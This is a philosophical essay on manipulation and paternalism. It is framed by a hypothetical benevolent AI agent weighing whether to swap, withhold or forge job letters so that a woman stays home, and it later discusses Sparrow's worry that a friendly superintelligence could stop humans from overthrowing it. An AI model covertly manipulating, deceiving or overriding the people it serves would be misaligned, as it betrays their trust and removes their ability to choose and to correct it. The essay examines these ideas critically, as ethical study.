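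Gorin rejects the whole approach, including the fallback claim that a manipulator who engages a person's reason must at least subvert it. In one of Gorin's cases, a ninety-year-old patient insists on a scarce treatment that her doctor does not want to give her. The doctor tells her, truthfully, that 10 per cent of patients do not survive, rather than that 90 per cent do, and she turns it down. The doctor has only exploited a quirk that was already in her thinking.

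Perhaps subverting someone's reason means stopping it from serving their ends, which would cover the doctor. But Gorin also describes Jacques, who believes that life without God would not be worth living. His cousin James, who stands to inherit, gives him the best arguments for atheism, and Jacques thinks them over and kills himself. Jacques's reasoning served his beliefs and values, so this definition would not cover James. One could reply that Jacques was wrong to see God's absence as a reason to die, and that James exploited the error. Gorin therefore adds a case with no such error. Someone plans to tell a friend an enormous lie in two months' time and prepares by giving the friend only sound advice and honest arguments. The plotter then has to leave the country and never tells the lie. The friend has benefited from the advice and arguments, but on finding the plotter's journal could fairly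 complain of having been manipulated from the start.

In a working draft, *Reasons and the Wrongness of Manipulation*, Gorin argues that manipulation requires neither deception nor harm. In one example, two colleagues are competing for a promotion, and one of them is a recovering alcoholic. The other drinks in front of her, offers her drinks and describes the pleasures of drunkenness until she relapses. He does not hide his reason or deceive her about anything else. Gorin's example of manipulation without harm is Mildred, who has dementia and what looks like an infection, and who refuses to go to hospital. She would go if her husband told her to, but he is dead. Her son Nathaniel waits until she mistakes him for his father, as she often does, then asks her to go, speaking as his father, and she agrees.

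These cases rule out some defences the agent might have used. If it told Ines on Monday what Friday's newspaper would say, so that she would trust it and believe a lie on Saturday, then by Gorin's reasoning it would be manipulating her even while telling her the truth.

### Trickery, pressure and indifference

In *Manipulative Actions*, Noggle (1996) treats manipulation as a kind of trickery. On this view, beliefs, desires and emotions have ideals. A belief should be true, for instance, and fear should fit the danger. A manipulator tries to make someone fall short of what the manipulator takes to be these ideals. Shakespeare's Iago, for example, leads Othello into false beliefs and baseless jealousy.

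The trickery theory has trouble explaining manipulation that works by pressure. Klenk's *Interpersonal Manipulation* describes a husband, a terrible cook, who tells his wife he will hurt himself unless she eats the lunch he has made. He manipulates her without trying to give her a false belief or an unsuitable emotion. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Noggle answered such cases in 2025 by widening trickery to cover getting someone to make any mistake, including acting against their own better judgment. This may not cover the husband's threat, because a wife who believes it might sensibly judge that she had better eat the lunch, and so make no mistake.

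Other philosophers count pressure as a form of manipulation. Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King describe a patient who is not convinced that a drug is the best course but takes it because refusing would upset the doctor. They place such cases between persuasion, which exerts no pressure, and coercion, which exerts so much that the person can hardly resist. But not all manipulation involves pressure, since Iago manipulates Othello without exerting any.

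Klenk argues that the manipulators in all these cases share one fault, which is that they do not choose their method for its power to show the other person reasons. On this view, an influencer avoids manipulating someone only by using a method that helps her see her reasons, and by choosing it for that purpose, so that the influencer would have picked another method if this one did not help her see them. Klenk's best example is a politician who cares nothing for the environment but wins votes with good arguments for protecting it. The voters reason well and reach a true conclusion, so the trickery theory does not count this as manipulation. Klenk does, because the politician would have used bad arguments just as readily if they had worked. Klenk compares manipulation to bullshit in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense, which is talk produced without regard for whether it is true.

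The applicant in the suit is a problem for Klenk's theory, since people choose interview clothes for their effect. Klenk accepts that lovers, bantering friends and the parents of young children often manipulate one another, and says that whether this is wrong depends on the setting. That keeps the theory consistent, but knowing that an act is manipulative then no longer helps us much in deciding whether to object to it.

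| Option | Hidden influence | Trickery (Noggle, 1996) | Pressure | Indifference (Klenk) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | No | No, if accurate | Only if the agent nags | Only if the agent would as soon have used a trick |
| Rival offer first | Yes | Depends on how it works on her | Only with a tight deadline | Yes |
| Offer withheld | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Rejection forged | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
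| Tastes shaped | Yes | No, if the agent thinks the new tastes are good ones | No | Yes |

Noggle's 1996 definition does not count the last row, shaping Ines's tastes, as manipulation. The agent sincerely thinks that a fondness for home is good to have, so it is not trying to make her fall short of anything. This is surprising, because the case looks like the most thorough manipulation on the list, and Gorin objects that Noggle overlooked paternalistic manipulation. A defender of Noggle could answer that Ines ends up with tastes that have no proper basis, which is a defect even if the tastes are good. Klenk replies that paternalists tolerate that defect but do not aim at it. For example, a cafeteria manager who puts the salad in front wants the pupils to eat it, and does not mind whether they do so for a good reason.

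The warning is also most likely to count as manipulation under Klenk's theory. An agent that warns Ines because it foresees that a warning will work, and would otherwise have forged a letter, is using the truth as just one of several ways to get the outcome it wants. Its concern for her doesn't excuse this, because in Klenk's view someone who cares about the outcome but not about how the other person reaches it seems manipulative. A benevolent agent with covert plans fits that description fairly well.

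### Which letter arrives first

The swapped emails are hard to classify because they could influence Ines in several ways. She might prefer the first job merely because it came first. That would be a mistake by her own standards, since the order has no bearing on which job is better. Under Noggle's theory, the swap would then be manipulation.

She might also take the city employer's silence to mean that it didn't want her, in which case the agent would have given her a false belief without saying anything. Gorin borrows a similar example from the philosopher Carol Rovane. You always take your umbrella when your housemates take theirs, so someone who wants you to take yours removes all the other umbrellas from the stand.

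Or Ines might have a policy of accepting the first job that is good enough, because an offer in hand is worth more than one that may never come. This policy is reasonable, so it is hard to say that the agent has induced a mistake. Klenk's theory still applies, because the agent chose the order for its effect.

The philosopher Alan Strudler's test gives the same answer in all three versions. He says influence is manipulative if it works "only because the person is unaware of that chain" of events. If Ines knew that the agent had held back the city letter for a day, she would discount the first job's head start, stop worrying about the silence, or wait a day before signing, so the agent is relying on her not knowing. If she would have signed anyway, the swap had no effect and the agent had no reason to make it.

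Some philosophers would still hesitate to call this manipulation, because the agent changes Ines's circumstances rather than acting directly on her mind. Claudia Mills, for example, uses the word only for some of the cases where the influencer works on what is inside the person. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the distinction with a case from Joel Rudinow, in which a man who wants a bed in a psychiatric ward pretends to a police officer that he is suicidal. The officer believes him and takes him to the hospital. The psychiatrist does not believe him, but the hospital's rules oblige her to admit him at the officer's request. The man deceives the officer, but he influences the psychiatrist only by changing her circumstances. The distinction is hard to apply, however, because changing someone's circumstances can also be a way of deceiving them, as when Iago drops a handkerchief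 where it will make Othello suspicious. The email swap resembles the handkerchief, since it affects Ines only through what she concludes from it. If the agent instead got the local employer to offer a higher salary, it would give her a real reason to stay, and she could see that reason for what it was.

The letters had to arrive in some order, but that does not excuse the agent. The same encyclopedia entry describes a train so crowded that passengers cannot avoid bumping into one another. A man on his way to a job interview takes advantage of this to bump a rival candidate out of the door just as it closes. He cannot excuse this by saying that some bumping was inevitable.

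So the swap is manipulation on most of these theories, but it still seems much milder than a forged letter. Cohen suspects that no definition will capture manipulation, and proposes treating it as a matter of degree. On Cohen's account, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises, an influence is more manipulative the more it resembles operating a machine. The relevant factors include whether the influence is hidden, exploits a psychological weakness, has effects the person does not want, and departs from what people expect in the situation. The swap is hidden and may exploit a weakness, but letters often arrive in odd orders, so it departs little from what people expect. Treating manipulation as a matter of degree fits most people's reactions better than a yes or a no does, but it gives the agent no way to determine how much is too much.

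### If it helps her, what is wrong with it?

Suppose the agent swaps the emails, Ines stays at home, and her life goes better than it would have in the city. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, few philosophers, if any, defend the view that manipulation is wrong only because it harms people, which would leave Ines with nothing to complain about. A more common view is that helpful manipulation is wrong *pro tanto*, meaning that something counts against it even when its benefits are large enough to justify it. It is difficult to explain what makes manipulation wrong in such cases.

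Manipulation can protect a person's autonomy, so lost autonomy may not always explain why it is wrong. The encyclopedia gives the example of Tonya, who has decided to leave an abusive partner but is tempted to go back. Her friend Irving manipulates her into sticking to her decision. He seems to be supporting her autonomy, yet it would have been better if he had found an honest way to do it. The philosopher Sarah Buss doubts that autonomy has much to do with why manipulation is wrong. She argues that a manipulator usually leaves the choice to the other person, and that a rational person would not want a life free of manipulation, since courtship, for example, involves a good deal of it.

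Massimo Renzo's explanation fits Ines better. He thinks manipulators use a person's own power to choose. An agent that forges the rejection relies on Ines's judgment rather than switching it off. Its plan depends on her reading the letter, giving up on the city and sensibly looking for work nearby. Renzo says this is wrong even when the manipulator aims at the other person's happiness, because the manipulator still does not treat her as free to decide whether and how to pursue her own ends. Better foresight would not remove this wrong, since it would only let the agent plan on more of what she will do. But Renzo's account, like Shiffrin's, does not cover how much this wrong weighs against ten years of addiction.

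*On Leaving Well Enough Alone* takes the more radical view that the manipulator has not helped at all. Its example is the film *Amélie*, whose heroine secretly arranges other people's happiness by, for instance, engineering a love affair and convincing a widow that the husband who left her had wanted to come back. According to the paper's "veto power view", pleasure, love and other goods are good for a person only if she is willing to have them. Someone who does not want a love affair now gains nothing from a blissful one. She can also veto how a good comes about, as when she wants to find love but does not want her friends to arrange it. If she is later glad of the affair, the matchmaker has changed what is in her interests rather than served the interests she had.

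This explains what is creepy about Amélie, but it works less well for Ines. Amélie hands out goods that nobody asked for, whereas the agent prevents a harm that Ines already wants to avoid. Ines could object only to how the agent did it, and it is hard to believe that this would make ten years without addiction worth nothing to her. The paper allows manipulation as a last resort for someone whose interests have "shriveled to a nub", as in depression. Similarly, Gorin allows a doctor to use a framing effect to help a severely depressed patient make the choice that fits her own considered judgment. Gorin thinks this is not even pro tanto wrong, because the patient is not responding properly to reasons and the doctor aims at something she has good reason to do by her own standards. Ines may meet the second condition but not the first, since there is nothing wrong with her mind at 22.

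Sophie Gibert thinks it is a mistake to look for a wrong that is special to manipulation. In her view, wrongful manipulation is wrong only because it infringes some other right. The worst options are clearly wrong on this view, since forging a letter infringes the employer's rights as well as Ines's, and withholding one infringes her right to her own mail. It is hard to name a right that the agent infringes by swapping the emails, unless people have a right not to have their affairs arranged behind their backs. Anyone who feels that the swap wrongs Ines probably believes in some such right.

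### Lies told for someone's good

Nathaniel's pretence is a paternalistic lie because he deceives his mother based on his own judgement of what is best for her. In *Paternalistic Lies* (2018), Matthew Lupoli, Emma Levine and Adam Greenberg ran seven studies comparing such lies, in which the liar has to assume what is best for the target, with lies that clearly leave the target better off. Targets appreciated the clearly beneficial lies but resented the paternalistic ones, even when these got them the outcome they preferred. They doubted that the liar meant well, felt that their choice had been taken away, and thought the liar had misjudged what they wanted. Liars who explained their good intentions repaired only some of the damage.

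Two of these complaints would be false if Ines made them, because the agent means well and does not have to guess. The complaint about lost choice would still be true. The studies cannot show how much it should count, because they measured how people feel about fairly minor lies after learning of them. People might feel differently about a lie that spared them ten years of addiction, and those who never learned of the lie would have no feelings about it.

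Levine's later *Community Standards of Deception* (2022) helps explain why Nathaniel seems easier to forgive than the forger. She found that people tend to accept a lie when the truth would cause pain and the hearer could do nothing useful with it. Mildred can no longer use the facts about her infection to decide what to do, but Ines could act on the facts about the city, for example by going there and avoiding the addiction.

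### Counsel from an agent that can predict the listener

All of this assumes that we can tell honest counsel from manipulation. In *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)*, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes doubts that anyone can draw the line in a principled way. He wants to build systems that do not manipulate people, so he needs a definition that still holds when the system understands people extremely well.

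Byrnes argues that we ordinarily distinguish manipulation from advice by treating a person's will as if it had no causes, when in fact it does. If Bob lies to someone about what a button does and they press it, we attribute the act to Bob's will and call it manipulation. If Bob tells them the truth, we attribute the act to their own will and call it advice. Byrnes says this seems natural only because we predict one another so badly. The better an agent can model Ines, the more clearly it sees that her wants come from her upbringing, her situation and the last thing anyone told her. It can foresee how a true sentence will change those wants as exactly as it can foresee how a lie will, so in choosing to say either one, it chooses what she will want.

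Byrnes thinks that much of the remaining difference between manipulation and acceptable influence is whether the speaker approves of it. People say "counsel" or "inspiration" for influence they like, and "manipulation" for influence they don't. People who become good at influencing others generally keep doing it and describe it in the flattering terms, and he expects a capable AI to do the same. A benevolent agent seems especially likely to, because it could always find a kind description of what it was doing. Asking Ines afterwards wouldn't settle whether the agent had manipulated her, because, as Byrnes points out, a successfully brainwashed person is happy about having been brainwashed.

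Byrnes considers definitions that might repair the distinction between counsel and manipulation. One compares what a person wants after the influence with what she would have wanted if the agent had done nothing. Max Harms, who proposed this for AI systems in 2024, admitted that it penalises good counsel along with manipulation and offered it only as a stopgap. Byrnes thinks less of it than Harms does, because even plain facts can change what people want. Under another definition, counsel moves a person towards what she would conclude after unlimited reflection in good conditions, and manipulation moves her away from it. Byrnes finds this worth considering, but he doubts that such reflection has a definite result and has no idea how to train a system to care about it.

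A third proposal is that the agent should supply information without aiming at any particular effect on what the person wants. Byrnes grants that this matches ordinary intuitions well, but he rejects it because nobody can explain something new and difficult without caring whether the listener understands, and what people believe affects what they want. He also rejects keeping the agent's impact small, since good advice can change a life as much as bad influence can. Defining agency as the ability to reach predictable goals by unpredictable means fails too, because someone brainwashed into wanting paperclips could still pursue them ingeniously. Finally, an AI could learn which influences people approve of, but it could also gradually change what they approve of.

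In the comments on Byrnes's post, Harms replied that his own comparison concerned what people want for its own sake, not their plans. Telling someone that the shop is closed changes her plan to go there but not her values, whereas telling her harrowing stories about pigs might change how much she cares about pigs. Byrnes then added a note that his criticism might be overstated, though he still could not see how to build the distinction into the kind of AI he studies.

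The distinction is useful in Ines's case. She already wants to avoid addiction, so a warning changes her plan but not her ends, whereas shaping her tastes changes her ends. But the forged rejection doesn't change her ends either, so Harms's test needs a second condition. Another commenter supplied one by proposing that an agent needs only honesty to change someone's predictions, but needs explicit consent to change her preferences. Together these rules allow the warning and rule out both the forged letter and the shaped tastes. They do not fully deal with selective truth, since the agent could tell Ines only about the addiction and leave out the friend. Pettigrew's difficulty about choices that change people's values also applies. If the agent does nothing, Ines will go to the city and pick up new values there, so even an honest warning that keeps her at home affects what she will care about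 at 32. The distinction makes sense only if it covers changes that the agent's words produce directly, and not everything that follows from where she lives.

A third commenter suggested that the result of counsel, unlike that of manipulation, depends on who is listening. An AI that wants a world full of pink ponies will persuade every listener to want ponies, whatever they cared about before, whereas a good adviser's listeners will reach different conclusions. This test identifies the salesman and the propagandist as manipulators, but a paternalist can easily pass it. The agent keeps Ines at home because of facts about her, and it might send her brother to the city.

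The commenter who wrote about "legitimate" changes of mind came closer to Ines's case. People usually expect their later opinions to be better informed than their present ones, but they make exceptions, such as for opinions they would form when drunk. Many people refuse heroin even though they know they would enjoy it and want more, because they do not accept that way of coming to want something. On this view, manipulation changes a person's mind in a way she would not accept in advance. Byrnes agreed that "legitimate" was a helpful word, but he thought it named a complicated bundle of human wishes without defining anything. The test of advance acceptance also can't be applied if the agent begins when Ines is four, since at that age she has no settled view about how her tastes should develop.

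Several commenters denied that the distinction depends on people having an uncaused will. One described deception as giving someone false beliefs so that she acts on the deceiver's preferences, and a fully predictable person can be deceived in this way too. This leaves open whether a person's choices are still her own when someone else has foreseen and arranged them.

The most promising suggestion revises the proposal that the agent should not aim at an effect. The agent may try as hard as it likes to make the person understand the evidence, but it may not try to control what she concludes. Byrnes's objection then loses much of its force, because the agent does care whether she understands. The rule also resembles Klenk's requirement that influencers choose a method for how well it shows people their reasons. It applies to the agent that knows a hundred honest ways of warning Ines, three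 of which would make her stay. The agent can't help knowing which three, but it can pick the warning that would give her the fullest understanding of what awaits her, including the friend and the work, whether or not that warning would make her stay.

Under this rule, counsel and manipulation differ in how the agent chooses its words, so the difference remains even if the agent gets better at predicting Ines. It is hard to check from outside because both ways of choosing sometimes produce the same sentence. The difference becomes visible when Ines has understood everything and still wants to go. An adviser following the rule then has nothing more to do, while an agent trying to stop her would look for something else to say.

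## Can a life guided by a stronger agent still be one's own?

An honest adviser would tell Ines everything about the city and let her conclude what she liked, but it would know her conclusion in advance. Many people find that unsettling even when nobody is deceived. The worry is much older than the debate about nudges, because theologians have long believed in an agent with complete power, goodwill and foresight.

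### Seeing a life and arranging it

In about 523 the Roman statesman Boethius wrote *The Consolation of Philosophy* in prison, awaiting execution. In its last book he worries that if God already knows everything a person will do, the person cannot do anything else. He answers that God stands outside time and sees every moment at once, as if from a high peak. Watching a man walk does not make him walk. If someone sees him walking, he must be walking, but only because nobody can see a walk that isn't happening, and he could still have stayed in his chair.

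On this view, God's knowledge depends on what Ines does. If she had stayed at home, God would have seen her at home. Such knowledge leaves her choices her own, but it cannot protect her. An agent that sees what will actually happen cannot use that knowledge to prevent it, because a prevented event would never have been there to see. To protect Ines, the agent has to foresee what would happen in lives she may never lead.

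But Boethius's God also guides people's lives. Earlier in the *Consolation*, Boethius compares God to a doctor who knows the state of each soul and prescribes good fortune for some and hardship for others. A doctor needs to know how the patient would respond to each possible treatment, and seeing the actual future shows only the response to the treatment given.

In 1588 the Spanish Jesuit Luis de Molina argued that God knows what every possible person would freely do in every possible situation. He called this *middle knowledge* because it comes between God's knowledge of everything that could happen and God's knowledge of what will happen. In Molina's account, God uses it to decide which people to create and which situations to put them in, and history then unfolds as planned without God forcing anyone's choice. Defenders of the idea often cite a story from the first book of Samuel. David,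 hiding from Saul in the town of Keilah, asks God whether Saul will come and whether the townspeople will hand him over. God answers yes to both questions, so David leaves, and neither thing happens. God has the same kind of foresight here as Ines's agent, and uses it to warn David.

Mostly, however, Molina's God guides people by arranging their circumstances. God knew that Peter would freely deny knowing Jesus if people questioned him in the high priest's courtyard. Nobody made Peter lie, but God could have kept him out of the courtyard, and then he would not have faced that choice.

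Suppose Ines would freely sign with whichever of two employers wrote first. She determines what she would do in each situation, and the agent determines which situation she faces. For a single decision, this may leave her a fair share of the control. But if the agent could determine the outcome of forty such decisions over her lifetime, it could choose among 2⁴⁰ lives, more than a trillion, all made up of her own free choices. Molina's followers point out that God cannot give a person just any life, since there may be things she would refuse to do in all circumstances. With a trillion lives to choose from, that limit would seldom constrain the agent.

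Someone who only sees what will happen doesn't raise this problem, because they don't select anything. Defenders of nudging would reply that the letters have to arrive in some order anyway, and that nobody thinks the post office controls Ines's life by delivering them. Does it matter, then, if a planner does what chance would otherwise have done? A thought experiment by Alfred Mele, who also devised the case of the dean and the brainwashers, bears on this question.

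### The zygote argument

In *Free Will and Luck* (2006), Mele imagines a goddess called Diana. She lives in a deterministic universe, one where the past and the laws of nature fix everything that happens. Diana wants a certain event to take place in thirty years' time. She works out exactly how to assemble a fertilised egg, or zygote, so that it will grow into a man who brings the event about, and she places it in a woman called Mary. The man, Ernie, grows up normally. He is sane, thoughtful and self-controlled, and nobody interferes with him again. Thirty years later he thinks the matter over and does what Diana planned. Mele builds an argument on the case:

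1. Because of the way Diana made him, Ernie does not act freely and is not responsible for what he does.
2. As far as freedom and responsibility go, there is no significant difference between Ernie and someone who grows from an ordinary zygote in a deterministic universe.
3. So nobody in a deterministic universe acts freely or is responsible for anything.

Mele does not commit himself to the conclusion. John Martin Fischer, who thinks responsibility is compatible with determinism, rejects the first premise. If an ordinary couple had conceived the same zygote, their son would have had the same thoughts as Ernie and acted for the same reasons. Fischer would hold that son responsible, and he does not see how Diana's plan, which was made thirty years earlier and changes nothing in Ernie's mind, could excuse Ernie. Fischer must then accept that Ernie would still be free even if Diana had planned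 everything he ever did.

Other compatibilists agree that Ernie is not free and reject the second premise instead. Oisín Deery and Eddy Nahmias argue that the source of an act is whatever the act depends on most reliably across different circumstances. In an ordinary life, that is usually the person's own deliberation. But a planner set on a result would have made different arrangements in different circumstances, so the act depends more reliably on the planner's intention than on anything in the person. This explains why a planner is worse than the post office, which would not have tried again if Ines had turned out to prefer the second letter.

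Incompatibilists accept both premises, and those who believe people are free conclude that the universe is not deterministic. Indeterminism offers Ines limited comfort, because in Molina's scheme God arranges people's lives even though nothing determines their choices.

If Ines's agent began shaping her tastes when she was four, her case would fall between Ernie's and that of Beth, the academic whose dean had her brainwashed. The brainwashers destroyed values Beth already had, while Ernie never had other values to lose. A child of four has a few values, which her parents are already changing, though less skilfully than the agent would. Mele's argument is about responsibility, however, and a person can be responsible for acts in a life that someone else has largely planned. Ernie might deserve praise for what he did and still be dismayed to learn about Diana.

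### The $250 gift

How much a helper takes over a person's life may depend less on how much help it gives than on how much it would have given if the person had acted differently. In *Free to Optimize*, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky (2009) worries that help from a far more capable agent could be so thorough that what people get no longer depends on what they choose, or so dependable that they stop trying, as some heirs to large trust funds do. A helper could avoid the second problem by pretending that it would never step in, but Yudkowsky rejects this because people want to steer their own lives, not merely to believe that they do.

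In his example of the first worry, an AI forecasts that a person will earn $999,750 if left alone. Its goal is for her to have at least $1,000,000, so it gives her $250 and then leaves her alone, and she earns the rest as forecast. On one view, she made 99.975 per cent of the money herself. On another, her work made no difference to the total, because if she had been going to do nothing, the AI would have foreseen that and given her the whole million.

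Suppose the AI gives everyone $1,000,000 outright. She still earns her $999,750, so she ends up with $1,999,750. The gift is four thousand times larger, yet Yudkowsky thinks it constrains her less, because every dollar she earns still adds to her total. The table compares the two policies for people who earn different amounts.

| What she would earn | Total if the AI tops her up to $1,000,000 | Total if the AI gives $1,000,000 outright |
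|---|---|---|
| $0 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| $500,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,500,000 |
| $999,750 | $1,000,000 | $1,999,750 |
| $1,200,000 | $1,200,000 | $2,200,000 |

If she would earn *e*, she ends up with the larger of *e* and $1,000,000 under the first policy, the top-up, and with *e* + $1,000,000 under the second. So under the top-up, her work makes no difference to her total only if she earns less than $1,000,000. If she earns more, she keeps all of it and the AI adds nothing.

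One objection is that her work matters in both cases. The AI has given her $250 and left, so if she stops working now, $250 is all she will have. Yudkowsky answers with Newcomb's problem, a puzzle in decision theory. A very accurate predictor has put a million dollars in a closed box only if it predicted that the player would take that box alone and leave a second box containing a small sum. Players who take only the closed box reason as though their decision settled what the predictor did earlier. Yudkowsky is one of them, so he asks what the AI would have given her if she had been going to be idle. Players who take both boxes treat the money as already in place, and they could regard the $250 as a small present. But if the AI waited until the end of the year and then made up any shortfall, both kinds of player would agree that her work added nothing unless she earned more than a million.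 A guardian that stays for life is more like an AI that waits.

Yudkowsky then raises a difficulty for his own view. Suppose the AI gives her the flat million because it has calculated that she will end up with exactly $1,999,750, the total it is aiming for. The gift, the work and the total are the same as before, but he admits that he would now object. He seems to care about how the AI decided as well as what it did, and he wonders how anyone could help a person with such particular demands. He replies that people care how some results are achieved, while in other cases they care only about the result. It would matter to him whether he had earned his own million, for example, but not who cured cancer. He adds that an AI would be unlikely to choose a gift of exactly $250 unless it were aiming at a total.

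A commenter on the essay put it more simply, saying that what matters is what the AI would have done if she had worked more or less hard. Another added that a difference in effort should lead to a proportionate difference in results. On this version, she needs to care only about the AI's policy, which other people could in principle check, and not about its private reasoning.

The same test distinguishes between two agents that treat Ines identically. Each swaps the emails, and she then signs with the local employer. If she had still preferred the city, the first agent would have done nothing more, while the second would have withheld the letter and, if necessary, forged one. Ines cannot reach the city under the second agent, whatever she prefers, even if that agent starts with an honest warning.

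Ines's decision may still be her own. In 1969 Harry Frankfurt described a man who decides to do something for his own reasons, unaware that someone else was ready to make him do it if he seemed likely to decide otherwise. The other person never has to act, and Frankfurt holds the man responsible. Similarly, if Ines hears the warning, thinks about it and stays, she has made up her own mind, even if a forged letter is waiting in a drawer to stop her from leaving. The letter would, however, take away her ability to leave.

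### Better rules instead of individual help

Yudkowsky suggests that a powerful agent might give people a world with better rules, stable and simple enough for them to understand and use, and otherwise leave them alone. He draws on the usual rationale for courts following precedent even though later judges should know more than earlier ones, which is that people can make plans only if they can predict what the courts will do. He also compares gods with gravity. People pray to gods because they think gods adjust events to individuals, but since gravity affects everyone alike, people have learned how it works and built aeroplanes.

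The philosopher Nicolas Malebranche similarly argued in 1680 that God acts by simple, general laws, and that this is why rain falls on the sea as well as on the fields.

Ines's agent could follow this advice by leaving her letters alone and instead making the city's drugs less addictive for everybody, or by setting up a good clinic there and telling people about it. She could go to the city, find the friend and the work, and perhaps avoid the addiction or recover from it sooner. But general rules will not save everyone, and an agent with foresight would know who would still be harmed. If Ines were one of them, the agent would have to let it happen. Yudkowsky claims only that he has not thought of a less damaging way to help people.

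One of his commenters doubted that good rules could be simple. Rules that spared people the worst harms might take so much judgment to apply that people would in effect be living under another mind, one strange to them. Someone replied in the same thread that judges also reason in complicated ways, but people can predict them because they think in similar ways, and could not predict a god like this.

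Foresight creates another difficulty. Because the agent knows what everybody will do under each possible set of rules, choosing the rules means choosing among whole histories, much as Molina's God does. But what happens to Ines under the rules still depends on what she does, whereas under the $1,000,000 floor it does not.

### The whispering earring

A guide that only gave advice would seem to leave every choice to the person. *Clarity didn't work, trying mysterianism* (Scott Alexander, 2012), a short story now known as "The Whispering Earring", describes such a guide. The earring first whispers to its wearer, "Better for you if you take me off." If she ignores this, it never repeats it, and advises her on other decisions. Its advice is not always the best possible, but it is always better than what she would have thought of, and it serves her happiness rather than any purpose of the earring's.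 An old book in the story records 274 wearers, who all regretted ignoring its advice and never regretted taking it.

At first the earring advises only on large decisions. Later it recommends bedtimes and breakfasts, and finally it speaks in a language of hisses and clicks that correspond to single muscle movements, which the wearer learns to follow without thinking. She usually ends up rich and much loved, with a large and happy family. A sage called Kadmi Rachumion questions the priests who prepare the wearers' bodies for burial, and they admit that the neocortexes had wasted away, while the parts of the brain that handle reflexes had grown. He then wears the earring for two hours, questions it, and advises the authorities to lock it in their deepest vault.

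Unlike Ines's agent, the earring does not hide its presence, and anyone can leave it in the box. So if something has gone wrong with the wearers' lives, deception is not an obvious explanation.

Some readers of the original post thought nothing had gone wrong. One asked why it mattered who was living such a successful life, as long as somebody was. Scott Alexander asked in reply whether that reader would swallow a parasitic worm that ate the brain, took over its host's goals, and then lived much the same life, only better. Another reader suggested that the wearer became a zombie with no inner experience. Alexander did not expect this, though he wouldn't rule it out, so his worry does not seem to depend on the wearer losing consciousness.

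*Contra The Usual Interpretation Of The Whispering Earring*, a 2026 essay, defends the earring, partly in answer to a post that had used the story to describe handing daily decisions over to the chatbot Claude. The essayist notes that the story never mentions any change in the wearers' goals, and argues that a parasite would be unlikely to begin by telling its host to take it off, as the earring does. If a wearer with almost no neocortex still behaves like herself and loves her family, the essayist reasons, her memories and plans must be stored somewhere, and the earring is the only candidate, so perhaps she has moved into it. In Greg Egan's story "Learning to Be Me", people similarly carry a jewel that learns to imitate their brain and eventually replaces it. The essayist, who takes stimulants for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD), also asks why effort should be sacred, since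 nobody accuses patients of betraying themselves when a drug helps them start tasks they already wanted to do.

The comparison with the jewel is the weak point, because Egan's jewel learns to make the choices its owner would have made, while the earring, by the terms of the story, makes different and better ones. Stimulants also lead to better choices, but the patient still makes them. Even if the earring contained a very faithful copy of the wearer, her life would still be guided by the earring's judgment instead of the copy's. The essayist concedes that the happy old wearer might be a perfect counterfeit, and that "no recorded regret" might only mean that wearers had become unable to express any.

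A reader of the *Contra* essay argued that nothing of the wearer would be left to move into the earring. People become who they are by interpreting advice, accepting some, rejecting some, and waiting uneasily to see whether they were right, and a wearer skips all of this. The reader compared two villagers whose lives look the same from outside, though one has weighed up village life, tried the city and come back, while the other has never thought about leaving. The essayist answered that the wearer and the earring together might still be doing all the thinking, only faster, since nothing physically realistic could reach the right answer without working it out. Even then, it is hard to tell which part of the thinking is the wearer's.

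A commenter on the original post objected that the withered brains make it too easy to refuse the earring, and proposed glasses that change how things look according to their consequences. Salad tastes amazing, a bad career move comes with an annoying voice, and the people who would make good partners look the most beautiful. The wearer sets the strength with a dial. She makes every choice herself, for reasons that feel like her own. The glasses resemble the agent's plan to shape Ines's tastes, with the large difference that she would know about them and could turn them down. Because she would have that control, it is much less clear that she would lose anything.

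In a later post, quoted in a discussion on the Hacker News mirror frontpage, the author wrote that the story was about "the dangers of becoming too powerful yourself", not about technology that fails to become part of its user. Another participant pointed out that he had introduced this explanation by admitting that the parable had not worked. The participant also thought it would be hard to fix, since the earring plainly has a mind of its own, and someone who reached perfect decisions with her own brain would have no reason to waste away.

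That criticism is fair to the story as written, but the author's reading fits its last lines, in which a commentator says it is well that people are so foolish, or what little freedom they have "would be wasted on us". If Ines always knew which option was best for her, she would have nothing to decide, however she came to know it. This raises a difficulty even for the agent's most innocent option, a truthful warning. One warning about one city leaves her much to work out, but a warning before every decision, even what to eat for breakfast, would gradually make the agent play the same role as the earring, even if each warning met every standard of honest counsel.

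### Domination

The earring has no power over people who leave it in its vault, but Ines cannot put her agent away. Some philosophers would object to its power over her even if the agent never used it. Their view comes from the republican tradition in political thought, revived by Philip Pettit in the 1990s, which holds that people are free only if nobody dominates them. *Friendly AI will still be our master* (Sparrow, 2023) quotes a definition on which one party dominates another to the extent that it can interfere, on an arbitrary basis, in certain choices the other could make. Interference is arbitrary if the party can choose it at will, without having to be guided by the other person's own view of her interests.

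On Pettit's view, a horse is not free even when its rider lets it go wherever it likes, because the rider still holds the reins. Laws often interfere with citizens without necessarily dominating them, provided that citizens can contest the laws and the government has to answer to them. Pettit's informal check for this kind of freedom is the "eyeball test": people pass it if they can look one another in the eye without fear or flattery.

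Sparrow applies this to a future superintelligent AI that cares about human beings. In 1970 the computer scientist Marvin Minsky said of such machines, "If we're lucky, they might decide to keep us as pets." Many researchers have since tried to work out how to make the machines friendly. Sparrow thinks this would not solve the problem, since the pets of kind owners are still pets. A friendly AI might ask people what they wanted and listen to the answers, but they could not stop it if it failed to convince them. The ultimate check on a government is that its citizens can overthrow it, but a superintelligence could prevent people from overthrowing it. He concludes that if there is a real risk of creating one, people should reconsider whether to research AI at all.

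Unlike the complaint that paternalism insults people, the domination objection does not depend on what the agent thinks of Ines or does to her, so the agent cannot use it to choose among its options. The agent dominates her just as much if it says nothing and lets her go to the city as it does if it warns her. Domination is a reason not to create such an agent, or for the agent to give up some of its power. But an agent that already exists and cannot give up its power still has to decide what to do about the letters.

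Some critics deny that unused power makes anyone less free. Matthew Kramer imagines a gentle giant who could subdue a whole village but has no wish to, and keeps to himself in the hills. If it is certain that he will never come down, the villagers can do everything they could do without him. The idealised agent may be even more reliable than the giant. It also wants nothing for itself, so the fawning that Pettit and Sparrow associate with domination would be pointless.

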